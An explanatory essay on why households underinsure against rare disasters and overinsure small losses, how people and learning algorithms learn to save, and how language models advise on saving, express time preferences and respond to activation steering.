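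These figures don't all reflect household choices. The worldwide losses include those of businesses, and many American homes face little risk of flooding. *Adaptation and Adverse Selection in Markets for Natural Disaster Insurance* (Wagner, 2022) provides better evidence from high-risk flood zones in 20 Atlantic and Gulf Coast states. Premiums there averaged only two thirds of homeowners' expected payouts, but more than 40 percent of homeowners had no policy. Using price rises that Congress imposed in 2012 and 2014, Wagner estimated that only about half of homeowners in these zones would pay a premium as high as their expected payout. In the standard theory, everyone who is averse to risk would pay at least that much.

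### Ignoring small probabilities

A rare large loss should be more worth insuring than a common small one with the same average cost. Suppose someone with logarithmic utility has 100 to spend this year. The table shows the most they should pay to insure fully against each of two risks, and the most they would pay if they treated any chance below 2 percent as zero.

| Risk | Average loss | Most they should pay | Most they would pay if they ignored chances below 2% |
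|---|---|---|---|
| 9% chance of losing 10 | 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1% chance of losing 90 | 0.9 | 2.28 | 0 |

Someone with such a threshold insures against likely losses they could easily bear but not against unlikely losses that would ruin them. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) describes laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. A threshold could explain this, but so could a utility function in which each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before.

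Later experiments gave mixed results. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009), in *Insurance Decisions for Low-Probability Losses*, tried to remove flaws in the earlier designs. When they held the average loss and the insurer's mark-up constant, people bought more insurance against the less likely losses, as the theory predicts. An earlier version of the paper, *Insurance Purchase for Low-Probability Losses* (2008), concludes that if people underinsure against catastrophes in real life, something other than the low probability must be responsible.

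In *Insurance Decisionmaking for Rare Events*, Kunreuther and Pauly told people how likely a hurricane was and how much damage it would do, then had them decide about insurance over several periods. About 63 percent made choices consistent with the standard theory. But *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment with large sums at stake, in which many people would pay nothing for insurance and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. Some people might therefore ignore risks below a threshold probability, while others do not.

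Experiments present people with a single risk, whereas a homeowner has to notice a risk before deciding what to do about it. Nobody can examine every unlikely danger, so a bounded agent has a good reason to ignore most of them. But small risks add up. Someone who faces 100 independent dangers, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of happening this year, has a 9.5 percent chance of suffering at least one. If they ignored every danger this unlikely, they would ignore all 100. A general reserve would help because its owner doesn't need to know which danger to expect.

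A short horizon makes a risk look smaller still. A 1 percent yearly chance of a flood becomes a 26 percent chance over a 30-year mortgage, but a homeowner who thinks about one year at a time may never do that calculation. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* describes the choice as a certain small cost against a chance of a much larger one. Over a single year, the certain cost usually turns out to be the worse option. A short horizon doesn't change the value of a one-year policy, since the premium also covers only a year, but it matters more for lasting protection. A flood barrier that costs 5 and prevents an average loss of 0.9 a year pays for itself in less than six years, but someone who looks only two years ahead will not build it.

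### Learning from recent floods

Many people buy insurance just after a disaster. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2014) tracked the number of flood policies per person in American communities before and after large floods. The number rose by 8 percent in the year of a flood and was 9 percent above its pre-flood level a year later. It then declined, and after nine years the effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The same thing happened after the next flood. Since few people had policies to begin with, a 9 percent rise still left most homes uninsured.

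Most of these communities had decades of flood records, so one more flood gave residents little new information. Suppose a town has flooded in eight of the past 50 years, or 16 percent. A flood the next year raises this to nine in 51, or 17.6 percent. But someone who remembers only the last five years, and had seen no flood in that time, will raise their estimate from zero to 20 percent. If there are no more floods, their estimate will be back to zero five years later.

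Gallagher found that homeowners changed their behaviour more than people using the full 50-year record would have. The pattern fitted a model in which people give recent floods more weight. Residents may forget older floods, or those who remember them may move away. Policy numbers returned to normal faster in communities with growing populations, which supports the second explanation, but counties with many new arrivals did not respond significantly differently from others.

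People also responded to floods they saw on television. In communities that did not flood but shared a television market with a flooded area, the rise in insurance was about a third as large as in the flooded communities. The rise was no larger when the two places had similar flood histories. Homeowners who were carefully estimating their own risk should have responded more in those cases, because the news was more relevant to them.

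Policyholders tend to cancel their flood insurance after a few years without a flood, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Reducing Losses From Extreme Events*. They may feel they have paid for nothing. But a homeowner with a 1 percent yearly risk has a 95 percent chance of going five years without a flood, so those years are almost no evidence that the danger has passed.

### Described risks and experienced risks

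People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a weather forecast, or from their own experience. Most people have only their own experience to go on when they decide whether to back up a hard drive. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) showed that when experimenters state the probabilities, people tend to act as if rare outcomes were more likely than they are, but when people have to learn by sampling the outcomes, they tend to act as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are.

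People who choose repeatedly between losing 1 for certain and a one-in-20 chance of losing 20 prefer the certain loss at first. After seeing the results of fewer than five rounds, they come to prefer the gamble. About 77 percent of people would not see the loss of 20 in five rounds.

People may overweight a disaster that is described to them partly because the description draws their attention to it. They also find small probabilities hard to use, and may shift toward a default such as 50 percent, as in Enke and Graeber's account. Someone who moves a twentieth of the way from 1 percent to 50 percent will act as if the risk were 3.45 percent.

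People who learn about a rare event from experience can underweight it without making such a mistake. If an event has a 1 percent chance of happening in each trial, the probability of never seeing it in 50 independent trials is 0.99^50, or about 0.61. The table shows what 1,000 people would see in 50 trials each, and what they would conclude if they relied on frequency alone.

| Times the event happened | Number of people | Estimated probability |
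|---|---|---|
| Never | 605 | 0 |
| Once | 306 | 2% |
| Twice or more | 89 | 4% or higher |

Their average estimate is correct, but most think the event never happens, and the rest think it is at least twice as likely as it really is. If they all used these estimates to decide on insurance, most would buy none and the rest would pay too much.

Any learner that relies on experience has this problem, including an AI system. If an event has a 1 percent chance of occurring in each trial, the learner would need 299 trials to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. Further analysis of 50 trials without the event would not reveal it. A sensible starting assumption helps. A learner that initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally plausible will estimate the risk at 1 in 52, or 1.9 percent, after 50 trials without the event, so it can prepare for something it has never seen.

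Researchers disagree about how much of the underweighting comes from small samples. In *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, Barron and Ursino (2013) describe Fox and Hadar's argument that sampling error accounts for it, but argue that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains. If they are right, a longer record would reduce the underweighting but not eliminate it.

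Telling people about a risk can make up for their lack of experience with it. In *Do Disaster Experience and Knowledge Affect Insurance Take-up Decisions?*, Cai and Song (2015) had farmers play insurance games with simulated disasters. Playing raised their purchases of real weather insurance by 46 percent, although it did not change how likely they thought disasters were. Telling farmers the actual probability of a disaster also had a strong effect, and it mattered more than the game among farmers who received both.

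### Good reasons to go without insurance

Homeowners might reasonably expect the government to help them after a disaster. After Tropical Storm Agnes in 1972, a federal agency approved $1.2 billion for victims, and Kunreuther and colleagues report that more than $540 million of it never had to be repaid. Aid on that scale could make insurance a poor purchase, but aid today is much smaller. Marcoux and Wagner (2023), in *Fifty Years of U.S. Natural Disaster Insurance Policy*, put the average at $4,500 and report that homeowners expect aid to cover 11 percent of their damage.

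In the earlier example, aid that covered 11 percent of the loss of 90 would reduce the most a person should pay for insurance from 2.28 to 1.60, which is still well above the average loss of 0.9. Aid would have to cover about a third of the loss before insurance priced at 0.9 stopped being worthwhile.

Distrust of insurers is another reason to go without insurance. A presentation to US insurance regulators at the NAIC (2026) described focus groups with 17 homeowners, who distrusted both insurance companies and the federal government. In the example, insurance at 0.9 would be worth buying if the person expected the insurer to pay at least about four in ten valid claims. But distrust of the government should make people want insurance more, if it leads them to expect less aid.

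Some policies are expensive. Earthquake cover for California homeowners cost $1,440 on average in 2025, on top of an average of $2,340 for the ordinary policy. The National Academies' *Paying the Price* (1998) reports that between 30 and 40 percent of California homes had earthquake cover when the Northridge earthquake struck in 1994, but fewer than 20 percent had it by 1997. If people were only reacting to recent disasters, the share should have risen, so higher prices or reduced supply probably played a part.

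It is less clear that flood insurance has been overpriced. Gallagher notes that most homeowners paid 30 to 40 percent more than the flood programme's estimate of their expected damage. But Wagner found that premiums in high-risk zones were well below actual costs. The programme's debt suggests that its estimates were too low. In 2025 it owed $22 billion, even after the government had forgiven $16 billion.

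Demand responds weakly to price. Wagner estimated that a 10 percent rise in premiums reduces the number of policies by about 2.5 percent. The programme has since begun to base premiums on each property's risk, and about two thirds of premiums rose in the first year. Insurance Business' *Booming private flood insurance hasn't solved America's coverage crisis* cites a December 2025 study which found that these increases substantially reduced take-up, especially in lower-income communities.

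Marcoux and Wagner doubt that lack of cash explains most of the shortfall. The average premium in high-risk zones is about 1 percent of median income, and many homeowners buy a policy the day after a flood. But an average can hide hardship, and a household struggling to pay this month's bills may be unable to afford even a cheap policy.

Marcoux and Wagner also considered whether homeowners underinsure because they can walk away from a ruined house and its mortgage. More than three quarters have at least as much equity in their homes as the average flood payout, so they would lose a lot by walking away. They estimate that public aid explains less than 15 percent of the gap between what people will pay for cover and what it costs. Insured people may also take less care to prevent damage, which raises the cost of cover, but this explains at most 25 percent of the gap.

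Misjudged risk is therefore the most likely explanation for much of the gap. About 40 percent of high-risk homeowners said they were "not at all worried" about flooding, and 60 to 70 percent gave a lower probability of flooding than official or scientific models did. Surveys like these may exaggerate how much people misjudge risk. Kunreuther and colleagues warned that people without insurance might say a flood was unlikely in order to justify a decision they had already made.

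### Paying too much to insure small losses

Many of the same households may be overinsured against minor losses. In *(Over)insuring Modest Risks*, Sydnor (2010) studied people's choice of home insurance deductible, the part of each claim that the customer pays. Most customers chose a low deductible, even though it raised their premium by far more than it saved them on average. The standard theory can explain these choices only if the customers were implausibly averse to risk.

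Suppose a household pays an extra $100 a year to lower its deductible from $1,000 to $500. If one household in twenty makes a claim each year, the lower deductible saves an average of $25 a year. With logarithmic utility and $50,000 to spend in the year, the household should pay no more than about $25.40 for it. A modest reserve would cover the additional $500 in a year when it had to claim.

The economist Kenneth Arrow noticed the same preference in health insurance. In a foreword to Kunreuther and colleagues' book, he recalled looking for a policy that would protect him against enormous medical bills. He was astonished that the one he found paid no more than $15,000 a year. He blamed this partly on insurers' caution and partly on buyers' lack of interest. Meanwhile, many people whose policies had deductibles were buying extra insurance to cover them.

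Experience may help explain why people focus their precautions on small losses. An event with a 10 percent chance of happening in each trial has only a 0.5 percent chance of never happening in 50 trials, so nearly everyone learns that minor losses happen, while most people have never seen a disaster. Experience does not explain why people pay several times what protection against small losses is worth.

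Lenders and insurers also influence which risks people cover. In Germany, more than 99 percent of residential buildings are insured against fire, storm and hail, but only about 57 percent of households are insured against flooding. More than 95 percent of American homeowners have a general policy, which usually excludes floods. Reinsurance News reports that some homeowners drop their flood cover after repaying the mortgage that required it.

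A household that buys a low deductible but no flood cover has a precautionary motive and is willing to pay for protection. It would be safer if it put the extra 100 dollars it spends on the low deductible toward flood insurance and paid for minor damage from savings. It errs as much in which risks it prepares for as in how much it spends, so a larger bank balance would not show that it had corrected the mistake.

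## Learning to save by trial and error, in people and in algorithms

Few people live through enough disasters to learn from them, but most incomes rise and fall often enough to give some practice at saving. In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that people could learn roughly optimal behaviour by trial and error, without solving the problem mathematically. If he was right, inexperienced savers would make mistakes at first and correct them later. How long this takes depends on how much they can learn from each attempt.

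In the two-period example, an agent learns almost nothing from trying each saving rule once. The patient agent earns 100 now and 150 or 50 next period, and should save 11.2. Suppose it doesn't know this and saves nothing in one life and 11.2 in another, then compares the utility it got from each. If its later income differed between the two lives, it will prefer the rule it used in the luckier one. If its later income was the same in both, saving will look better only if that income was low. The agent therefore has a 50 percent chance of choosing the better rule. To raise that chance to 95 percent, it would need to live about 4,300 lives under each rule and compare the average utilities.

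Real savers also have to wait decades to see the full cost of spending a little more this year, because it leaves less for next year and for every year after that.

### Judging a rule by its results

Allen and Carroll (2001), in *Individual Learning About Consumption*, tested Friedman's idea on simulated consumers. Their income averages 1 a year, with a 20 percent chance each of 0.7 and 1.3. They cannot borrow, and their savings earn no interest. The optimal rule for this problem is a curve with no exact formula, but a straight line comes very close to it:

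spending = 1 + 0.23 × (money available − 1.24).

Under a simple rule, a consumer whose savings plus this year's income add up to 1.24 years' income spends one year's income and keeps the rest, which is about three months' income. A consumer with more than that also spends 23 cents of each extra dollar. Someone who knew the optimal rule would pay only 0.3 percent of a year's income to avoid having to use this simple rule forever, but 57 percent to avoid having to spend everything they had each year.

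The simulated consumers searched 400 rules of this kind for a good one. They tried each rule for a set number of years, added up the utility it gave them, and repeated the trial from the same starting point. They then chose the rule with the highest average total. Allen and Carroll counted a choice as good if it cost less than 5 percent of a year's income, and only 20 of the rules met that standard. The table shows the results for consumers who started with no savings.

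| Trials of each rule | Total years of experience | Consumers who chose a good rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trial of 10 years | 4,000 | 7% |
| 200 trials of 10 years | 800,000 | 13% |
| 10 trials of 50 years | 200,000 | 46% |
| 50 trials of 50 years | 1 million | 68% |
| 200 trials of 50 years | 4 million | 86% |

After 4,000 years, these consumers were barely more likely to succeed than if they had picked a rule at random, which works 5 percent of the time. Repeating short trials helped little, because each ten-year trial doesn't count money left at the end and so makes rules that run savings down look better than they are.

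Even a consumer who knew to compare only four rules would need about 10,000 years to do so. Allen and Carroll therefore suggest that people learn from each other. They cite Lusardi's finding that people were more likely to have prepared for retirement if an older sibling had already retired. But they warn that people who learn from each other do not always find a good rule.

### Learning from each year's mistakes

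Savers can get useful feedback much sooner if they know what to look for. Howitt and Özak (2014), in *Adaptive consumption behavior*, gave simulated consumers the same problem and the same kind of rule, but had them adjust it every year. Each consumer compares what an extra dollar would have been worth last year with what it is worth now, after discounting. If it is worth more now, the consumer spent too much last year and changes the rule to spend less.

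Suppose the agent in the two-period example saves nothing. If its next income is 50, an extra unit is worth 1/50 then, compared with 1/100 when it made its choice, so the error is 0.01 and the agent should have saved more. If its next income is 150, the error is 0.0033 and the agent should have saved less. The first error is three times as large as the second, so on average the errors push the agent to save more. After 11 lives without saving, there is a 97 percent chance that the errors add up to a push toward saving. Finding the right amount to save would take longer, but the agent needs far less experience than if it compared the results of whole lives.

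The average loss among Howitt and Özak's consumers fell to about 2 percent of consumption after 10 years and about 1 percent after 25. After 500 years, more than 90 percent of them were using a rule with a loss of less than half a percent. Özak (2013) showed that a class of such methods leads consumers to the optimal rule.

Howitt and Özak's consumers learn faster because they start with more knowledge. Allen and Carroll's consumers know only how much utility a rule gave them. Howitt and Özak's also know that a dollar saved will be available next year, and how much an extra dollar would help them at any level of spending. Howitt and Özak acknowledge that this takes some economic sophistication, but consumers in a version with simpler mathematics also learned good rules.

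Consumers learned faster still when they partly copied their neighbours, even if they didn't check whether the neighbours were doing well. In some settings, they then needed fewer than 100 years to reduce the loss to half a percent.

Trial and error can also keep people from saving. In nearly all of Howitt and Özak's main settings, spending everything left consumers better off than a randomly chosen rule did on average. Someone who spends all their income and experiments without guidance will therefore often do worse, and may conclude that saving doesn't help. Undersaving could then persist even in people with no present bias. Consumers also learned more slowly when they could borrow, possibly because their mistakes did them less harm.

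### Saving games in the laboratory

In a game, people can play through several financial lifetimes in an hour or two. Brown, Chua and Camerer (2009), in *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments*, had students play such a game for money. An earlier version in Brown's thesis, *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (2008), describes the design. The 72 students, from universities in Singapore and California, each played seven lifetimes of 30 periods. Their income in the game tended to grow over each lifetime but varied much more than typical American incomes. They could not borrow, and high spending early in a lifetime reduced the points they earned from later spending, as if they had become used to luxury.

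The students saved too little at first, even though they knew how their income would vary and a spreadsheet showed how many points each choice would earn in the current period. Half of them learned only from their own results and came close to optimal saving within four lives. The other half first saw the decisions of three earlier players (the highest earner, the lowest earner and one chosen at random) and came close within one or two lives. The two groups had different random incomes, so luck may explain part of the difference.

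The students made 120 decisions over four lives, while Allen and Carroll's consumers needed about a million periods. The students must therefore have used some understanding of the problem, not just their scores. They were also unusually good at analysis, so other people might need more practice. Households outside the laboratory can't start over, so they may resemble the students in their first life more than in their fourth.

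Ballinger, Palumbo and Wilcox (2003) had players talk directly to each other to study how people learn to save across generations. According to a later interpretation of the results, reported by Brown, most players looked only two periods ahead. Such players would have little reason to build up savings for the rest of a long life.

Duffy and Li (2016), in *Lifecycle Consumption Under Different Income Profiles*, also found that players on average spent too much early in life and too little later. In the model that best fitted their data, one type of person spent the optimal amount given their circumstances and the other spent their income as it arrived. An average shortfall in saving can therefore hide large differences between people, some of whom save well from the start.

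### Thirsty players and borrowing limits

To separate inexperience from present bias, Brown and colleagues ran another version of the game in which thirsty people spent their income on sips of a drink. Some received each drink immediately and others ten minutes later. Present bias should have affected only the first group, because the second had to wait even for the current period's drink. Both groups faced the same problem, so a lack of skill should have affected them equally.

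People who received their drinks immediately overspent more. *Learning and Visceral Temptation in Dynamic Saving Experiments* reports an estimated beta of 0.6 to 0.7 for this experiment, similar to several estimates from real saving behaviour. The estimates from the game played for money were outside this range. Inexperience and present bias therefore seem to be separate causes of undersaving, and practice with money may not prepare people for immediate temptation. However, we may not learn much about how people weigh this year against the next from their preference for a drink now over one in ten minutes.

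Inexperienced players do not always save too little. In *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings* (Duffy and Orland, 2025), people played a game in which each life lasted three periods. Incomes ranged from 35 to 105 for some players and from 60 to 80 for others. Each person played 15 lives in which they could borrow in the second period and 15 in which they could not. Someone with a low income in the first period should save more, or borrow less, if they know they cannot borrow in the second.

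The borrowing limit had no such effect on saving, although players responded to differences in income risk largely as the theory predicts. Duffy and Orland attribute the missing effect mainly to debt aversion. Players tended to avoid borrowing even when it would have helped them, so a ban on it made little difference. Avoiding debt also meant that they tended to keep too much money in bad periods. Their choices moved 13 to 25 percent closer to the theory during the experiment, and players who did better on a test of careful reasoning made smaller errors.

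### Learning algorithms with the same problem

In reinforcement learning, an AI agent uses the rewards that follow its choices to make better ones. *Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026) applies one such method, Q-learning, to 50 simulated households that could lose their jobs. Each household has a neural network that estimates how much its savings will be worth to it in the future. Every quarter, the household spends the amount that seems best, finds out whether it has a job, and corrects the network if things turned out better or worse than expected.

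The households begin with networks whose estimates closely match those of a perfectly rational planner. But after 50 quarters they spend more overall than the planner would, which over time leaves them with smaller reserves. They have an ordinary discount factor and no present bias, so the overspending must come from how they learn.

How much a household saves depends on how much difference extra savings seem to make. Suppose a household estimates that its future will be worth 50 if it has 10 saved and 54 if it has 20, so the extra 10 seems worth 4. If it has 10 saved and one of its members loses a job, it lowers both estimates, but it lowers the first more because that one matches its current savings. The estimates might fall to 47 and 53, so the extra 10 now seems worth 6 and the household saves more. If good news instead raises the estimates to 53 and 55, the extra 10 seems worth only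 2 and the household spends more.

When Kaplowitz gave a household a run of employment, it overspent at every level of wealth. A household given a run of unemployment saved more than the rational planner when it had little wealth but overspent when it had a lot. An employed household in this model has a 53 percent chance of keeping its job for ten more quarters, so many households learn mostly from periods of employment, which probably contributes to the overspending.

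In a longer simulation, a household's rule moved away from the optimal one, but further experience had corrected most of the error by quarter 240. That is 60 years, longer than most careers. These households learn from each quarter only once, and an algorithm that stored its experiences and learned from them repeatedly might make smaller errors.

Other algorithms learn to save from scratch. Gabriele, Glielmo and Taboga (2025), in *Heterogeneous RBCs via Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained 20 simulated households in a standard model of an economy with unemployment. All the households shared one neural network, so each learned from what happened to the others. Before training, they built up very little wealth. After about two million training steps, they built up much more and, as in the standard solution, spent a large share of their wealth when poor and a small share when rich.

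In a simpler model, a single household came close to the optimal rule after 10,000 to 100,000 steps. If each step were a quarter of a year, that would take 2,500 to 25,000 years. An algorithm can get this much practice in a simulation, but a person has only one lifetime of experience and what others can teach them.

Like the students in their first life, these untrained households kept too little in reserve without being biased toward the present. Practice removed much of the shortfall in both cases, so a beginner's low saving is poor evidence of how much the same agent will save with experience. But when Gabriele and colleagues changed the model so that some households earned no return on their wealth, those households learned to spend almost everything. This may have been close to the best they could do, although they had no wages when unemployed and so still had some reason to keep a reserve.

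Agents need less practice if they already know how saving works. *Structural Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Agent Macroeconomics* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models households that know their own budget and how their income varies, and have to learn only how wages and interest rates behave. In the same standard economy, the method took 55 seconds on a powerful chip to find saving rules close to the accepted solution. Yang and colleagues do not consider this a realistic model of how people learn. But like Howitt and Özak's consumers, these households learn quickly because they don't have to discover from their rewards alone that money saved today will be available tomorrow.

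## What current AI models choose between now and later

The algorithms in the previous section learned to save from simulated experience. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn first from huge amounts of text, including much advice to save. A model might therefore advise people to build up a large reserve but still run out of money when it manages a business itself.

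### A lifetime of advice from GPT-5.2

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) simulated people who follow a chatbot's financial advice every year of their adult lives. The researchers first asked 1,000 American adults to write to an AI adviser. Each person described their finances, then asked how much to spend over the coming year and how to invest their savings.

The 1,000 simulated people start work at 22 with no wealth, retire at 65 and die by 90. Their pay varies, they may lose their jobs, and they cannot borrow. For each simulated year, the researchers matched each person with a prompt from a respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and changed any figures in the prompt to fit. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 replied, and a smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts. One 26-year-old had an after-tax income of $62,223 and $24,380 in savings. GPT-5.2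 recommended an emergency fund of three to six months' essential expenses and regular investments. The smaller model turned this advice into $44,378 of spending and $17,845 of saving.

In every age group, more than a fifth of the real respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, while almost all the simulated people had more than that by age 30. Only 6 percent of the real respondents brought up keeping money within easy reach, but it appeared in 84 percent of GPT-5.2's replies.

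Choukhmane and colleagues used a standard life-cycle model to measure how patient this advice was. They looked for the yearly discount factor and relative risk aversion that made the model best match people's wealth during their working lives and the share of it they held in stocks.

| Model | Who wrote the prompts | Yearly discount factor | Relative risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Respondents | 1.034 | 5.3 |
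| GPT-5.6 Terra | Respondents | 1.032 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Respondents | 1.054 | 5.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | Researchers | 0.990 | 4.7 |

A discount factor above 1 gives next year more weight than this year. At 1.034, utility 30 years away counts 2.7 times as much as utility now. At 0.96, the factor that Scholz and colleagues assumed for American households, it counts 0.29 times as much. Someone who followed this advice exactly would save too much by the standard of a life-cycle model with ordinary preferences.

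The advice might make more sense if people wanted to leave money to their children, but respondents rarely mentioned this. Choukhmane and colleagues also suggest that GPT-5.2 may set high targets because people tend to fall short of them. For the last row of the table, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 full details of each person's finances, along with expected returns and tax rules, and told it to act as a professional trained in life-cycle planning. The discount factor then fell below 1, so the model's extreme patience depends on the prompt.

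Some of the recommended saving may come from rules of thumb. About 31 percent of the recommended saving rates were multiples of 10 percent. Someone who always saves 20 percent of their pay can build up a lot of wealth without weighing the present against the future, like the habitual saver in the first section.

GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 4 percentage points more of income when a prompt mentioned inflation, a recession or similar worries, and about 10 points less when it mentioned financial hardship. The increase was a response to the user's concern, which may be a poor guide to the actual risk. It looks like a precautionary motive, but the simulated people given the worried prompts faced the same risks as everyone else.

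People who are less used to asking AI for financial guidance may also get different advice. Prompts from respondents who had not recently used AI for this purpose led to 5.7 percent less wealth at age 60 than prompts from those who had, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended less saving. Recommended spending also varied when the researchers submitted the same prompt five times, with a median standard deviation of about $3,200 a year.

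### A reserve that people hardly use

When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's recommended spending fell by about as much. In the life-cycle model, spending hardly fell, because people drew on their savings. Real households also cut their spending after a job loss, but many have little saved.

In the two-period example, the patient agent spends 88.8 in the first period and can spend 61.2 in the second if its income falls to 50. But if it halves its spending because its income has halved, it spends 44.4 and leaves 16.8 unspent. It would have been better off saving nothing, since it could then have spent 100 in the first period and 50 in the second. If it lived longer, it could still use the money later, but the reserve would not have helped when its income fell.

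GPT-5.2 had no memory of earlier years, so after a job loss it had no record of having recommended an emergency fund. The missing memory can't be the whole explanation, because the results were nearly the same when the researchers added each person's savings and other circumstances to the prompt. With the researchers' own, more detailed prompt, spending fell less after a job loss and recovered sooner.

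The advice was just as conservative about spending down wealth in retirement. More than 98 percent of recommended withdrawals were 4 percent of a person's wealth or less, in line with a popular rule for retirees. Almost nobody in the life-cycle model withdrew that little.

GPT-5.2's advice would therefore help people build the reserve that many lack, but it would not help them keep their spending steady when income falls. The simulation also assumes that people follow the advice exactly. Many people already know they should have an emergency fund, so another recommendation to start one may change little.

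### Which payment a model would choose

A model's advice depends on what it has learned about other people's needs, but researchers have also asked models which payments they would choose themselves. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. They summarised the answers with a hyperbolic discount rate, k, at which a payment D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its amount.

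A human comparison group had a discount rate of about 0.013, and the models' rates were between a third and an eighth of that. At these rates, 100 dollars in 180 days is worth about 30 dollars now to a person and between 56 and 77 dollars to a model. The models were much more patient than people but far less patient than GPT-5.2 advised, since its advice would make the later payment worth about 100 dollars now. Step-by-step reasoning made one small model more present-biased and a slightly larger one unusually patient.

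A language model's answers to a questionnaire about taking money now or later are hard to interpret. O'Donoghue and Rabin pointed out that even people's choices between earlier and later payments may reflect interest rates more than patience. The model also never receives the money and has no expenses to pay with it.

Some models may choose between money now and money later by calculating compound interest. Erdem and Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, asked seven models, 100 times each, how much they would need to receive in one year, or in ten years, to find it as attractive as 100 dollars now. For ten years, the median answer across the models was 259 dollars, which is what 100 dollars grows to at 10 percent compound interest. If the models calculated it that way, they avoided exponential-growth bias, but their answers reflect an assumed rate of return rather than a preference for money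 now or later.

Erdem and Ashok used the answers to estimate beta and delta, the two parts of the quasi-hyperbolic model. If X is the answer for one year and Y the answer for ten, then

delta = (X/Y)^(1/9) and beta = 100 / (delta × X).

The paper reports a delta above 1 for four models, but these estimates are probably a mistake. In its own table, the models' median answers range from 100 to 110 dollars for one year and from 150 to 310 dollars for ten years. The highest delta these ranges allow is 0.97, from answers of 110 and 150 dollars.

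The other unusual result, a beta of 1.13 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, is consistent with the table. If a model's answers treat 100 dollars now as equal to 100 after one year and 310 after ten, its delta is 0.88 and its beta is 1.13. Those answers add nothing for waiting the first year but a lot for waiting another nine, whereas people with present bias discount the first year more heavily than each later one.

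The models also treated gambles very differently from most people. They were willing to pay about 6,000 dollars for a 60 percent chance of winning 10,000, which is the gamble's average payoff. An agent that always valued gambles this way would have no prudence, so prudence would give it no reason to save against an uncertain income. The risk aversion of 5.3 in GPT-5.2's advice, however, implies a strong precautionary motive. These results come from different models, but the contrast is a reason not to infer from a model's advice how it would treat its own resources.

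### Inconsistent answers

Some models do not seem to have a stable time preference to measure. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) varied both the delay and the extra money a model would receive for waiting. Alibaba's small Qwen3-4B model needed less extra money to wait when the delay was longer, which no ordinary form of discounting can explain. The larger Qwen3-8B needed more for longer delays, as one would expect, although it hardly discounted over short ones.

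Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B also sometimes failed to account for a deadline. They offered it a choice between 20,000 dollars in six months and at least 100,000 dollars in ten years, and told it that only results within a period of one to five years mattered. The larger payment would arrive too late to count, but the model chose it about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude models, chose correctly at least 95 percent of the time. The smaller Claude models used a simple rule that failed over longer periods.

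A model's answers can also change with the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained to reason before answering chose later payments when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. A single questionnaire therefore measures how a model chooses under one prompt.

More capable models may be more consistent but not more rational in every respect. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 questions that psychologists had used to reveal biases in people. Ten tested beliefs, such as judgments of probability, and six tested preferences.

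| Model | Belief questions answered rationally, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (older) | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (newer, small) | 5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (newer, large) | 10 |

Newer and larger models answered the questions about preferences more like people do. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions, the newer but small Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the large Claude 3 Opus to four. Bini and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models' preferences more human, and that larger models form better beliefs because they have more data and computing power.

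If the same pattern held for saving, more capable models would forecast their needs better but might also share people's dislike of waiting. This is only indirect evidence about saving, because half the preference questions tested how people weigh gains, losses and probabilities in gambles. The models are also several generations old. Tak and colleagues found that models that reason before answering come closer to maximising average winnings, which suggests that newer models may not have human-like preferences.

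### Changing time preference inside a model

Researchers can also change a model's time preference by altering its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Mráz and Shenk (2026) recorded these activations while Qwen3-32B processed short-term and long-term answers to 400 questions. They subtracted the average for the short-term answers from the average for the long-term ones. Adding this difference to the activations while the model answers a new question should push it toward long-term choices, and subtracting the difference should push it toward short-term ones.

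They tested this with choices between money now and more money after a delay of one hour to ten years. The model had seen no such choices when they calculated the difference. The last column of the table shows how many times larger the later payment had to be before the model would wait, averaged over all the delays.

| Steering | Chose the later payment | Required size of the later payment |
|---|---|---|
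| Toward the short term | 36% | 8.34 times |
| None | 55% | 2.67 times |
| Toward the long term | 80% | 1.12 times |

The effect was largest for long delays. When Mráz and Shenk steered the model toward the short term, it always refused to wait ten years, even for 100 times as much money. When they steered it toward the long term, it would wait ten years for less than twice as much. Random changes of the same size had smaller and less consistent effects, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the result.

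However, the changes in the table were large and may have affected more than the model's attitude to time. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract than short-term ones, and Mráz and Shenk acknowledge that their method may have picked up this difference too. When they had the model plan trips, moderate steering toward the long term made its plans more sensible, but very strong steering made them worse.

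Rios-Sialer and colleagues used a similar method on Qwen3-4B and raised the odds of a long-term answer by a factor of about 3.4. Stronger steering reduced the quality of the model's output.

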